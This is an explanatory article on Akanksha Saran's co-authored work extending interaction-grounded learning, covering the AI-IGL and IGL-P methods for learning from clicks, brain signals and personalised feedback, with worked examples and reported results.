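# Akanksha Saran's work on interaction-grounded learning

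## Learning from feedback when no reward is given

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) is a reinforcement learning setting in which the system is not given the reward. It instead observes feedback after each action, such as a click or a brain signal, and has to work out what the feedback means while learning how to act. Akanksha Saran, a computer scientist who studies how machines can learn from people, co-wrote two papers that extended IGL to kinds of feedback that the first IGL method could not handle.

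The people who run a news recommender, for example, want readers to be satisfied with the articles they get, but readers seldom rate anything, so engineers tend to reward the system for clicks instead. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, the second of Saran's two papers, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) call the click-through rate the field's gold standard but list its flaws. Poor articles with teasing headlines attract clicks, so a system that maximises clicks learns to promote clickbait. In a 2018 study of online news reading that they cite, users clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Time spent on the page is a doubtful substitute, since an earlier study found that it also varies with an article's topic, readability and length.

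Engineers respond by adjusting the formula, often for years. IGL instead has the learner infer what a click means. The methods differ mainly in what the learner has to assume about the feedback, and the amount of work they save the designer depends on those assumptions.

### Saran's route to the problem

Saran came to IGL from robotics. During her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, she studied the signals people give, often unintentionally, while teaching a machine. The earliest such work on her publication list, *Research*, is a 2018 system that let a robot follow a person's gaze in real time. In a 2019 study of people demonstrating tasks to robots, data on the teacher's gaze improved subtask recognition by up to 6%, and reward inference and policy learning on a single-step task by up to 67%. In 2021 she and her co-authors used gaze to train systems that imitate human players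 of Atari games. Averaged over 20 games, performance rose by 95% to 390%, depending on the imitation method. In a 2022 study of speech, people teaching a robot arm conveyed similar content in words across conditions, but the length and expressiveness of their speech varied.

The Atari method rewards a network for attending to the parts of the screen the player looked at, so its designers had already decided how to use the player's gaze. In IGL, the learner has to work out how to use such a signal.

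Saran began working on interaction-grounded learning (IGL) as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. Tengyang Xie, John Langford, Paul Mineiro and Ida Momennejad had named and formalised IGL in a 2021 paper, and others had studied similar problems since at least 2014. Her first contribution was the eight-author paper *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022), which credits her and Xie with equal contributions in a footnote. The second paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, lists its six authors alphabetically, according to her publication list, so the order does not indicate how much she contributed. Neither paper gives further detail on who did what, and the results are the authors' joint work.

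She then joined Sony AI, where she continued to work on unspoken signals. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024), which lists Saran last of six authors, reports two exploratory studies that found that tone of voice carries information about how a task is going. *EyeO* (Saran, Alber and colleagues, 2025) deals with typing by eye movement. When an eye tracker drifts out of calibration, people compensate by looking slightly off target, which makes the error hard to detect from their gaze. The paper proposes recalibrating while the person is reading, when they have no reason to compensate. Stackforce's *Akanksha Saran*, a third-party profile, says she left Sony AI for Adobe in Bengaluru in May 2026, but it is the only source for the move.

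### One round of the setting

IGL modifies the contextual bandit, an older model that recommender systems use widely. In each round of a contextual bandit, the learner sees a *context* x, such as a description of a reader, and chooses an *action* a from K options, such as the articles it could show. It then observes only the reward of that action. A *policy* π maps each context to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward that the best available policy would have collected minus the total that the learner collected.

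A round of IGL begins in the same way. The environment draws a context, and the learner sees it and picks an action. The environment then generates a *latent reward* r and *feedback* y, both of which may depend on the context and the action. In the basic version, r is 1 if the reader is satisfied and 0 if not. The feedback may be a single click or a recording with thousands of numbers in it. The learner sees y but never r. After many rounds, it has to use only the triples (x, a, y) to find the policy with the highest value V(π), the average latent reward that the policy earns.

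Maghakian and colleagues define regret as in the ordinary bandit, although an IGL learner could never calculate its own regret. The learner also needs a *reward decoder*, a function ψ that takes in the feedback and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the reward behind it. With a good decoder, the rest is an ordinary contextual bandit problem with estimated rewards in place of observed ones.

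### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A learner cannot always determine what the feedback means, however much data it has. Xie and colleagues prove this with an example in which the feedback only repeats the context and the action, and these together determine the reward.

Suppose a site has younger and older readers and two articles, one on sport and one on politics. The only feedback is a log of which kind of reader saw which article. This log would be the same whether younger readers like sport and older readers like politics, or the reverse. A learning algorithm would therefore learn the same policy in both cases, and if that policy is right in one case, it shows every reader the wrong article in the other. More data would not help, because it would also be the same in both cases.

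In the first world of the example, each line of the log determines the reward, so a decoder can recover the reward from the line without error. But the opposite decoder fits the data equally well, so some restriction on how feedback and reward are related has to come from outside the data. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024), a later paper by other researchers, starts from the same point.

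### The 2021 solution

Xie, Langford, Mineiro and Momennejad made the strong assumption that the feedback depends only on the latent reward. Formally, y is *conditionally independent* of x and a given r. Once we know whether the reader was satisfied, knowing who the reader was or which article they saw does not help predict the feedback. Maghakian and colleagues explain that, for a recommender, this means all users express their preferences in the same way about all content.

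The second ingredient is a *baseline policy* b that the designer knows to be bad. Choosing at random will often do. The method then searches for the policy and the decoder together, and picks the pair that maximises

J(π, ψ) = V(π, ψ) − V(b, ψ),

where V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward, that is, the average of ψ(y) when π chooses the actions. In words, the method looks for a way of acting and a way of interpreting feedback such that, under that interpretation, the way of acting does much better than the bad policy. The subtraction matters. Without it, a decoder that returns 1 for all feedback would give every policy a perfect score.

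It is not obvious that maximising a score which the learner partly makes up should lead to real reward. A few lines of algebra show why it does. Write ψ₁ for the decoder's average output when the latent reward is 1, and ψ₀ for its average output when the latent reward is 0. Because the feedback depends on the reward alone, these two averages are the same whatever the context and whatever the action. A policy that earns the reward in a share V(π) of rounds therefore has the decoded value

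V(π, ψ) = V(π)·ψ₁ + (1 − V(π))·ψ₀ = ψ₀ + V(π)·(ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The same holds for the baseline, with V(b) in place of V(π). Subtracting one from the other cancels the lone ψ₀ and leaves

J(π, ψ) = (V(π) − V(b)) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The first factor is the true improvement over the baseline in latent reward, which nobody observed. The second is the quality of the decoder, which is 1 if the decoder separates success from failure perfectly, 0 if its output is unrelated to the reward, and −1 if it completely reverses the two. The learner can estimate the left-hand side from its data, and maximizing it improves both factors on the right.

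Suppose the site has ten articles and each reader would be satisfied by exactly one of them. Satisfied readers click 80% of the time and dissatisfied readers 10% of the time. Random choice satisfies one reader in ten. If the decoder counts a click as success, its quality is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and a policy that always finds the right article scores (1 − 0.1) × 0.7 = 0.63. Although a fifth of satisfied readers never click, the best policy still scores highest, because noise in the feedback shrinks every policy's score by the same factor. The smaller differences are harder to measure, so the guarantee that the best policy can be learned from a reasonable amount of data also requires the feedback after a success to be well separated from the feedback after a failure, as *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* notes.

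### Why random actions must usually fail

The product of two numbers is also positive when both are negative. The learner could therefore decode every click as failure and every absence of a click as success, and then look for the policy that readers like least. In the example, this reversed decoder has quality −0.7, and the policy that never shows the right article differs from random choice by 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The product is 0.07, well below 0.63, so the method rejects the reversed decoder, but only because random choice already did so badly that a policy could not do much worse.

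The IGL papers use the term *symmetry breaking* for the step of deciding which of the two decoded states means success. If the available decoders include the reverse of each one, the learner picks the correct reading when the baseline policy earns less than the midpoint between the best and worst policies. When exactly one of K actions is right, the best policy earns 1, the worst earns 0, and random choice earns 1/K. Three actions are therefore enough in principle to put random choice below the midpoint of 1/2, and ten give a comfortable margin.

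With only two actions, comparison with random choice cannot distinguish the correct interpretation of the feedback from the reversed one, however rare success is. Every policy has a mirror policy that always picks the other action, and together the two earn the sum of both actions' rewards. Random choice earns half that sum, so it falls midway between the best policy and its mirror, which is the worst policy. With two articles, one of them right for each reader, the correct interpretation scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the reversed one scores (−0.5) × (−0.7) = 0.35. The tie remains if most readers dislike both articles. If the best policy satisfies one reader in five and the worst satisfies none, random choice satisfies one in ten, and both interpretations score 0.07. A designer with two actions needs a different policy that is known to be bad, or some other knowledge about the reward.

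Jessica Maghakian and Saran explained the two conditions to a general audience in AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), using the example of a newly adopted dog called Lassie whose owner cannot ask her what she likes. They call the conditions "rare rewards" and "consistent communication". Lassie must dislike most of what the owner tries at random, and her reactions must depend on whether she is pleased. If she barks at nearly everything, barking probably does not mean she is pleased. They justify the first condition on the grounds that an owner whose random choices always pleased her would have little to learn. There is also an algebraic reason for it, since an owner whose random choices please her too often may learn the reverse of her preferences.

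The phrase "consistent communication" also understates the 2021 assumption, which requires the feedback to depend on the reward and nothing else. The news site example used to introduce the problem already breaks this rule. Suppose each of the ten articles is the right one for a tenth of the readers, but one is clickbait, with a headline that 90% of readers click whether or not the article satisfies them. A policy that shows everyone the clickbait has a decoded value of 0.9, while one that gives each reader the right article reaches only 0.81. The baseline subtracts the same amount from both, so the method prefers the clickbait, which satisfies one reader in ten. The averages ψ₁ and ψ₀ now depend on which article the reader saw, so the score no longer splits into two factors, and the learner makes the same mistake as the hand-written click counter. In 2022, Xie, Saran and their co-authors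 addressed the case where feedback depends on the action as well as the reward.

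## When the feedback also reflects the action taken

Feedback also depends on the action in brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into commands. These interfaces were the main motivation for Saran's first paper on IGL. Xie and colleagues give the example of a person who imagines a digit while a machine tries to guess it from the person's brain activity. The machine displays its guess, the person sees whether it is right, and a scanner records the brain's response.

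Here the context is the brain activity while the person imagines a digit, the action is the digit shown on the screen as a guess, and the latent reward is 1 if the guess matches the imagined digit. The feedback is the brain activity recorded after the guess appears, which reflects both the sight of the digit and the person's judgement of whether it is right. Both involve the parietal cortex, a brain region, and functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, is too slow to separate them in time. The recording therefore differs between a correct 7 and a correct 8, which violates the 2021 assumption that feedback depends on the reward alone.

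The paper gives two medical examples of feedback that also reflects the action taken. If a doctor asks a patient in a coma whether they are happy, the patient's brain responds to the question as well as to the feeling. Some people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, type with an eye tracker. When the tracker corrects its estimate of where they are looking, their eyes react both to the correction and to whether they got the key they wanted.

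Xie and colleagues replace the 2021 assumption with a weaker one, that the feedback y is conditionally independent of the context x given the action a and the reward r. The feedback may now reflect the action in any way. But once we know which digit was on the screen and whether it matched, the recording must contain no further information about the digit the person had in mind.

### A perfect policy with a score of zero

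A small example in the paper shows how badly the 2021 method can fail under the weaker assumption. There are ten contexts and ten actions, each numbered from 1 to 10 and equally common, and the right action is the one with the same number as the context. The feedback is (a + r) modulo 10, which is the last digit of the sum of the action's number and the reward. After action 1, for example, the learner sees 1 if the action was wrong and 2 if it was right. But after action 2, a feedback of 2 means the action was wrong.

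The 2021 decoder takes only the feedback as input, so it cannot distinguish these two cases. Each of the ten feedback values appears in a tenth of the rounds under both the perfect policy and random choice, which serves as the baseline. Every such decoder therefore gives the two policies the same average, so the perfect policy scores 0.

The policy that always chooses action 1 is right in one round out of ten, so the feedback is 1 in 90% of rounds and 2 in the rest. A decoder that returns 1 for a feedback of 1, and 0 for anything else, gives this policy an average of 0.9 and the baseline an average of 0.1. The score is the difference, 0.8, so the 2021 method ranks this policy above the perfect one. The paper gives a score of 0.9 for a decoder that returns 1 for a feedback of 2, but that calculation mistakenly treats action 1 as correct in every context. The true score with that decoder is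 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The paper's conclusion still holds because the first decoder gives a score of 0.8.

Showing the action to the decoder would not be enough if the rest of the 2021 method stayed the same, because a decoder could then return 1 whenever the action is 1 and ignore the feedback. With this decoder, the policy that always chooses action 1 scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the same score as the perfect policy with a perfect decoder.

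### One decoder for each action

The method in the 2022 paper, AI-IGL ("action-inclusive" IGL), avoids this by learning about each action separately. The learner first collects data by acting at random, then sorts the rounds by action. The 7 looks the same in every round where the machine displayed it, so it cannot explain why the recordings from those rounds differ. Under the weaker assumption, the reward is the only remaining link between context and feedback. If the brain activity before the guess helps to predict the brain activity after it, that must be because some guesses were right and others wrong.

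To use this link, AI-IGL fits two functions for each action. A reward predictor f estimates the reward from the context, and a reward decoder ψ estimates it from the feedback. Since both are estimates of the same reward, they should agree. Agreement alone is too easy, however, because two functions that always return 0 agree perfectly. The method therefore also makes shuffled pairs, in which it combines the context of one round with the feedback of another round that had the same action. The two functions should often disagree on these, because the context and the feedback come from different rounds. For each action, AI-IGL minimises

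L(f, ψ) = average of (f(x) − ψ(y))² over real pairs − average of (f(x) − ψ(y))² over shuffled pairs.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of comparison between real and artificial pairs contrastive learning.

If the person imagines a 7, an 8 or a 9 equally often, one third of the rounds in which the machine displayed a 7 are matches. Across all the rounds with a displayed 7, a perfect predictor and a perfect decoder give the same output on every real pair. On shuffled pairs, their outputs differ when one half comes from a match and the other from a mismatch, which happens in 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases. Their L is therefore −4/9, while two functions that always return 0 have an L of 0.

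The algebra resembles that of the 2021 objective. Shuffling changes which context goes with which feedback, but it leaves the two collections as they were. When we multiply out the squares, the terms in f² and ψ² therefore cancel, and what is left is −2 times the covariance of f and ψ, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Under the weaker assumption this equals

L(f, ψ) = −2ρ(1 − ρ) · (f₁ − f₀) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

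Here ρ is the share of rounds with this action that succeed, f₁ and f₀ are the predictor's average outputs after success and after failure, and ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the same averages for the decoder. The learner can estimate the left-hand side without seeing a reward, and minimising it pushes both differences on the right as far from zero as possible. The method has no signal to learn from if the action always succeeds or always fails, because ρ(1 − ρ) is then zero, or if the context gives no clue to whether the action will succeed, because f₁ then equals f₀.

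### Breaking the symmetry action by action

The product stays the same when both differences change sign, so a predictor and a decoder that both treat matches as failures also reach −4/9. More data cannot show whether matches are successes or failures, because an environment with every reward reversed and the feedback for success and failure swapped would produce identical data.

The designer must therefore supply a baseline policy for each action and know whether that action succeeds more or less than half the time when the baseline policy chooses it. Choosing at random works if every action, taken regardless of context, would fail in most rounds. In the digit task, a 7 on the screen is right a third of the time, so a correct decoder averages about 1/3 over those rounds and a reversed one about 2/3. If the average is above 1/2, AI-IGL swaps the decoder's two outputs. After checking every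 action, it fills in the decoded rewards and passes the data to an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm, which learns the policy.

In one respect, AI-IGL requires more of the designer than the 2021 method, because one fact about the baseline as a whole is no longer enough. Suppose 60% of a news site's readers would enjoy one particular article, but the designer assumes that every article disappoints most readers. AI-IGL then reverses a correct decoder for that article and shows the article to the people who dislike it. The designer can prevent this by declaring the article popular, but has to know that most readers would enjoy it.

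AI-IGL can work with fewer actions than the 2021 method, which cannot use random choice as its baseline when there are only two. AI-IGL instead compares each action with a fixed threshold of one half, so two actions are enough if both usually fail. This threshold works only because there are two reward states, and Xie and colleagues leave rewards with more than two levels to future work.

### What the theorem guarantees

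The paper's main theorem is that, with enough data to determine the direction for every action, the learned policy is very likely to be close to the best available policy. Apart from any error the bandit algorithm adds, the gap in latent reward shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times the data halves it.

The data the theorem requires grows with the cube of K, the number of actions. One factor of K comes from choosing actions at random, which spreads the rounds over K actions. The other two arise because the proof assumes that each action succeeds in one round out of K. This makes ρ(1 − ρ), and therefore the signal in the objective, roughly proportional to 1/K, and a signal half as strong takes four times as much data to detect. Going from three digits to ten would multiply the requirement by about 37. The cube is an upper bound, and the paper notes that the error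 bound improves by a factor of √K if the learner fits entirely separate functions for each action.

The theorem also assumes that, for each action, some available decoder can recover the reward from the feedback without error. The reward may be random, but the feedback must determine its value. Clicks do not meet this condition, since some satisfied readers never click and some dissatisfied ones do.

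The ten-article news site shows what can happen without it. Clicks on its clickbait article carry no information about satisfaction, so the objective doesn't determine that article's decoder. The comparison with one half still keeps the clickbait article's average decoded reward to at most 0.5, while any other article averages 0.8 with the readers it satisfies. Given enough data, the nine in ten readers who would be better off with another article get that article, whereas the 2021 method shows everyone the clickbait.

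A less extreme headline can cause a different error. Suppose an article satisfies one reader in ten, and 90% of satisfied readers and 60% of dissatisfied readers click on it. Then 63% of all readers click, so AI-IGL reverses a correct decoder and treats a click on that article as a sign of failure.

### Results on labelled data

Xie and colleagues tested AI-IGL on tasks with known rewards, which they hid from the learner. They compared it with the 2021 method and with a contextual bandit that receives the rewards directly, which shows roughly how well a learner could do without having to decode the feedback. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over 20 runs. The paper doesn't report a contextual bandit result for the fMRI task.

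| Task | Reward visible | 2021 method | AI-IGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, feedback depends on action and reward | 87.6 | 9.2 | 83.6 |
| Handwritten digits, feedback depends on reward only | 87.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| 271 OpenML datasets | 58.0 | 15.7 | 35.7 |
| The 83 largest of these | 58.4 | 11.9 | 50.1 |
| Simulated fMRI, 1% noise | – | 32.6 | 89.1 |
| Simulated fMRI, 5% noise | – | 33.8 | 76.6 |
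| Simulated fMRI, 10% noise | – | 33.3 | 64.3 |

In the handwriting task, the learner receives an image of a digit and guesses the digit. The feedback is an image of the digit (a + 6r − 3) modulo 10, where a is the guess and r is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. An image of a 6 therefore means success after a guess of 3 and failure after a guess of 9. The 2021 method does no better than chance, while AI-IGL comes within four points of a learner that is given the reward. The two methods do equally well in a version of the task where the feedback depends only on the reward, as the 2021 method assumes.

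In 2024, Hu, Farnia and Leung proposed an alternative in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*. Their method keeps the 2021 assumption and looks for the decoder that comes closest to satisfying it. When they replaced 10% of the feedback in a similar digit task with images that depended on the action, their method reached 73.6% and the 2021 method reached 21.6%. They did not compare it with AI-IGL.

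The larger test used 271 classification datasets from OpenML, a public collection. The learner chose a label for each example, and the reward was 1 if the label was correct. Every dataset had at least three labels, none of which covered more than half the examples, so random choice was a suitable baseline for every action.

AI-IGL more than doubled the accuracy of the 2021 method but fell 22 points short of the learner that saw the reward. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, the gap was only 8 points, which fits the theorem's requirement for a lot of data. AI-IGL did very poorly on some small datasets. On one with 625 examples and three labels, it was right 25.0% of the time, compared with 46.1% for always giving the most common label and 85.8% for the learner that saw the reward.

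The feedback in this test was the pair (action, reward), so the learner only had to work out which number was the reward and which of its values was good. The test therefore shows that AI-IGL can handle feedback that includes the action, but not that it can extract a reward from a messy signal.

The 2021 method probably failed at this simple task because a decoder can score well by looking only at the action. A policy that always gives one label, with a decoder that returns 1 for that label, can score close to 1 − 1/K. The correct decoder gives a policy that is right 58% of the time only about 0.58 − 1/K. The method would then settle on a single, more or less arbitrary label, which is consistent with its average accuracy being below the 25.3% achieved by always choosing the most common label.

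### The simulated brain

The fMRI experiment comes closer to the intended use. Xie and colleagues used an open-source simulator based on real human scans to generate activity in a small block of the parietal cortex, with 64 numbers for each event. In each of 666 trials, a simulated person imagined a 7, an 8 or a 9, saw the machine's guess, and judged it. The context was the activity during imagination, and the feedback was a weighted average of the activity while seeing the guess and while judging it.

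The 2021 method stayed at chance, which is one in three. AI-IGL was right 89.1% of the time with 1% noise, but only 64.3% with 10%. There is no result for a learner that sees the reward, so we cannot tell how much of this decline comes from misread feedback and how much from the difficulty of recognising an imagined digit in a noisy scan.

No live person took part. With two seconds for each event and seven seconds between events, 666 trials would take about five hours in a scanner. Xie and colleagues suggest a portable alternative, fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen with light, but it would need the same number of trials. AI-IGL also learns from random actions, which are harmless when the action is a digit on a screen. The other uses they propose include a prosthetic arm controlled by brain signals, where random actions would mean random movements. They warn that performance could be unstable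 if people use the method inappropriately in high-risk settings.

The simulation also makes the method's central assumption easy to satisfy, because the researchers combined only perception and judgement in the feedback and left out the activity that represents the imagined digit. A real person comparing a 7 on the screen with an imagined 8 is presumably still thinking of the 8, and the recording may show it.

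AI-IGL can learn the wrong thing if the feedback also reflects the action taken. In rounds where the machine displayed a 7, the recording might reveal the imagined digit as clearly as it reveals the judgement. A predictor and a decoder that both detect "the person imagined an 8" would then agree on every real pair and disagree on 4/9 of the shuffled ones, exactly as they would if they both detected a match. The baseline policy cannot distinguish these cases either, because an imagined 8 and a match each occur a third of the time. In practice the trace of the imagined digit might be much fainter than that of the judgement, in which case AI-IGL would learn to detect the match, but only an experiment with real people could show that.

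*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) also describes the independence assumptions of both the 2021 and 2022 papers as often too restrictive in practice. In a recommender system, the context includes the user, so AI-IGL has to assume that all users react the same way to an article they like.

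## When people express satisfaction differently

People react to recommendations differently. Maghakian and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which older users' click-through rates were more than three times those of younger users, and another that found men more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* (2023), a summary by four of the same authors, adds that older adults click on clickbait more often, so a system that maximises clicks will show them more of it. In their AIhub article, Maghakian and Saran use tail wagging to show that the same signal can mean different things: Lassie the dog wags her tail because she is excited about dinner, while her housemate, Garfield the cat, wags his because he is outraged at being served kibble.

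One answer would be to train a separate learner for each person. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) imagined a smart speaker that learns how its user signals pleasure or annoyance. Their method allows this because it does not assume that any particular signal is good, but a signal must mean the same thing throughout the data. A site with a million readers would therefore need a million learners, each with enough data to learn from scratch.

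IGL-P, the personalised method in Saran's second paper, trains one learner for everyone. It assumes that the feedback y is conditionally independent of the action a given the context x and the reward r. This allows people to signal the same reaction differently, but requires each person to signal it the same way for all content.

| Method | Assumption | What it means on a news site |
|---|---|---|
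| 2021 method | y is independent of x and a, given r | Reactions vary neither between readers nor between articles |
| AI-IGL (2022) | y is independent of x, given a and r | Reactions may vary between articles but not between readers |
| IGL-P (2023) | y is independent of a, given x and r | Reactions may vary between readers but not between articles |

IGL-P does not replace AI-IGL, because each allows a kind of variation that the other rules out. Maghakian and colleagues accept that real feedback can depend on both the content and the person. They consider the problem intractable if that dependence is unrestricted, and they leave finding a workable restricted version to future work.

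AI-IGL's contrastive learning does not work here either. It fits separate functions for each action, and the equivalent here would be separate functions for each context. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) that this is infeasible because there may be infinitely many contexts.

### Guessing the action from the reaction

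IGL-P instead trains a model to predict which item the system showed, given the reader and their reaction. Maghakian and colleagues call this *inverse kinematics*, a term from robotics and animation for working out a movement from its result, such as the position of a robot's hand.

The guess is informative because of the independence assumption. If a reader's reaction depends on the item only through whether they liked it, the reaction can help to identify the item only by revealing the reward. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

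P(a | x, y) = sum over r of P(r | x, y) · P(a | x, r).

The left-hand side is the probability that the learner took action a, given the reader and the reaction. The learner can estimate this probability because it knows which action it took in every round. On the right-hand side, the first factor decodes the reward from the reaction, and the second is the probability of the action given that reward.

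The data alone do not determine the two factors. Swapping the reward labels for any one reader leaves the sum unchanged, and so does scaling one factor up and the other down by the same proportion. The paper adds an assumption for each problem. When the system chooses at random, every reader must be neutral (r = 0) more than half the time, and the reaction must determine the reward without error.

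Now suppose the reaction was a neutral one. The sum reduces to a single term,

P(a | x, y) = P(r = 0 | x, a) · P(a | x) / P(r = 0 | x).

The first probability on the right is at most 1, and the one we divide by is more than 1/2, so the result is less than 2 · P(a | x). Therefore, if the reaction makes the action more than twice as probable as before, the reward cannot have been neutral.

Suppose the system shows one of five items at random, each with probability 0.2, so the threshold is 0.4. If the reader likes exactly one item, their "liked" signal identifies it with probability 1, while their neutral signal leaves the other four at 0.25 each. Only the liked signal exceeds 0.4, so the rule is right. The rule is also right if the reader likes two items, because the liked signal then gives each of them a probability of 0.5, and the neutral signal gives each of the other three 0.33.

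But if the reader likes three items, the liked signal gives 0.33 and the neutral signal gives 0.5. The rule then treats the neutral signal as success and the liked signal as indifference, so the learner will show this reader the two items they do not care about. The designer of AI-IGL has to know whether each action usually fails, while the designer of IGL-P has to know that every reader likes few of the items. IGL-P's condition fails for any reader who is offered mostly things they like.

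In the paper, the method relies on how strongly a signal depends on the item. The plain-language account in AIhub describes it less precisely, as learning which signals are rare for each pet. A rare signal can be uninformative. If someone presses "share" on one item in a hundred regardless of what it is, each of the five items still has a probability of 0.2 after a share, and the rule leaves the reward at 0.

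### Why two reward states are not enough

The method described so far assumes that a reader either likes an item or is indifferent to it. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) first presented the method in a workshop paper, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*. They report that a version with two reward states sometimes maximised obviously negative feedback when they ran it on data from a real product. People ignore most of what they see, so strong dislike can be as rare as strong approval.

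Suppose the reader likes one of the five items, hates another and is neutral about the other three. The signals for liking and hatred each identify their item with probability 1, above 0.4. The rule correctly classifies both reactions as not neutral, but with only two states it has to count both as success. In the AIhub version, Lassie shakes with fear at the neighbour's lawnmower, and a two-state learner would try to make her shake more often.

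IGL-P(3) therefore has three states: satisfied (r = 1), indifferent (r = 0) and dissatisfied (r = −1). To distinguish the two extremes, the designer declares some feedback *definitely negative*. A dislike is an obvious candidate. This feedback must never follow a good outcome and must sometimes follow a bad one, but it need not follow every bad one. The method assumes that it follows each bad outcome with the same probability α, which the designer sets. The decoded reward is then

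- 0 if P(a | x, y) ≤ 2 · P(a | x);
- −1/α if P(a | x, y) > 2 · P(a | x) and the feedback is definitely negative;
- 1 if P(a | x, y) > 2 · P(a | x) and the feedback is not definitely negative.

The penalty is larger than 1 because most bad outcomes may be unlabeled, and the formula counts those as successes. If dissatisfied readers press "dislike" a fifth of the time, α is 0.2 and the penalty is −5. An item that a reader always hates then scores −5 in a fifth of the rounds and +1 in the rest, for an average of −0.2, which correctly places it below a neutral item.

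The average is still much milder than the true value of −1, which matters when reactions to an item vary. Suppose an item delights a certain type of reader 30% of the time and upsets them 70% of the time, and the alternatives are neutral. Its true value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, but its decoded value is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the learner prefers it to the neutral items. A designer who knows the true rate of dislikes can correct this by lowering α. With α at 1/9, the penalty is −9 and a hated item averages exactly −1.

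The workshop paper tests IGL-P(2) and IGL-P(3) on simulated users with five signals: like, dislike, click, skip and no reaction. When the users had only two reward states, IGL-P(2) improved steadily. With three, it alternated between optimizing for satisfaction and optimizing for dissatisfaction. IGL-P(3) converged quickly and never optimized for dissatisfaction, although dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time and skipped the item otherwise. It learned without being told that skips indicated dissatisfaction. It learned more slowly when dislikes were rarer, but performed well once its interpretation of the signals had stabilized.

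### Noise and clickbait

In that simulation, each signal belonged to exactly one reward state. The workshop paper acknowledges that real data are noisier, because people sometimes produce each kind of feedback by accident, and it leaves the theory of the noisy case to future work.

The rule can tolerate some noise. On the ten-article news site, readers click on the right article 80% of the time and on each of the others 10% of the time. A click therefore raises the probability of the right article from 0.1 to 0.8/1.7, or 0.47. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so a click on the right article counts as a success, while an accidental click on another article does not.

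Clickbait is harder to handle because it makes the reaction depend on the article. Suppose again that everyone clicks on one article 90% of the time, whether or not it satisfies them. For a reader who would be better off with a different article, the probability that a click came from the clickbait is 0.9/2.5 = 0.36, and the probability that it came from the right article is 0.8/2.5 = 0.32. Both are above 0.2, so IGL-P(2) gives the clickbait an average reward of 0.9 and the right article 0.8. It therefore shows everyone the clickbait. The 2021 method also does this, but AI-IGL does not.

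Dislikes can keep IGL-P from favoring clickbait. If disappointed readers click on the clickbait 70% of the time and press "dislike" 20% of the time, IGL-P(3) with α at 0.2 gives the clickbait an average reward of 0.7 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.3, and so chooses the right article. This depends on the one signal whose meaning the designer supplied, and it works only if enough disappointed readers use the button.

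### Running the method

IGL-P learns the action predictor and the policy together. In each round, the learner receives the context, and the current policy assigns a probability to each action and picks one. After the feedback arrives, the predictor estimates how probable the chosen action is given the context and the feedback. The formula turns this estimate into a decoded reward, and an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm learns from it as if it were an observed reward. The predictor then updates on the action the learner took. The method can also learn from an older system's records if they include the probabilities with which that system chose its actions.

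The threshold relies on most reactions being neutral, but a good policy makes neutral reactions less common. IGL-P corrects for this by weighting each round by 1/(K · P(a | x)) when it trains the predictor. With five actions, one that the policy chooses 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it chooses 5% of the time gets a weight of 4. The weighted data then resemble what the learner would have seen if it had chosen actions at random.

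Maghakian and colleagues used Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, to test whether the method can learn opposite codes. They had in mind words like "terrific", which once meant "inspiring terror". The learner saw a description of a plot and the identity of one of 100 simulated users, then guessed the forest type. The user replied with one of 100 words. Half of the words were good and half were bad, but half of the users had the meanings reversed. The learner did not know which words were good or which users reversed them.

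A decoder that uses only the word, as in the 2021 method, cannot learn here, because every word is praise from half the users and a complaint from the other half. The IGL-P predictor represented each user and each word as a point on a plane. After training, both the users and the words had separated cleanly into two groups, so the learner had recovered both codes and identified who used which. This was possible because many users shared each code, so feedback from one user helped the learner interpret feedback from others. The simulation satisfies the method's assumptions by design, with two reward states and no accidental words. The paper's other experiments, on Facebook news and a Microsoft image recommender, are less clear-cut.

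### Later theory

The 2023 paper supports IGL-P with experiments but gives no bound on its regret. Mengxiao Zhang, Yuheng Zhang, Haipeng Luo and Paul Mineiro gave the first such bound for personalised feedback in 2024. Mineiro had also worked on the earlier IGL papers, but Saran was not involved in the 2024 work.

Zhang and colleagues note that Maghakian and colleagues derived their rule for rewards that are fixed for each reader and item. If the reward is partly random, a threshold of twice the original probability can miss it. Suppose a reader likes one of five items 90% of the time and each of the others 35% of the time. Under random choice, the reader is neutral in 54% of rounds, as the rule requires. But when the reader likes an item, the probability that it is the favourite is only 0.9/2.3 = 0.39, just below the threshold of 0.4, so every decoded reward is 0 and the learner never finds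 the favourite.

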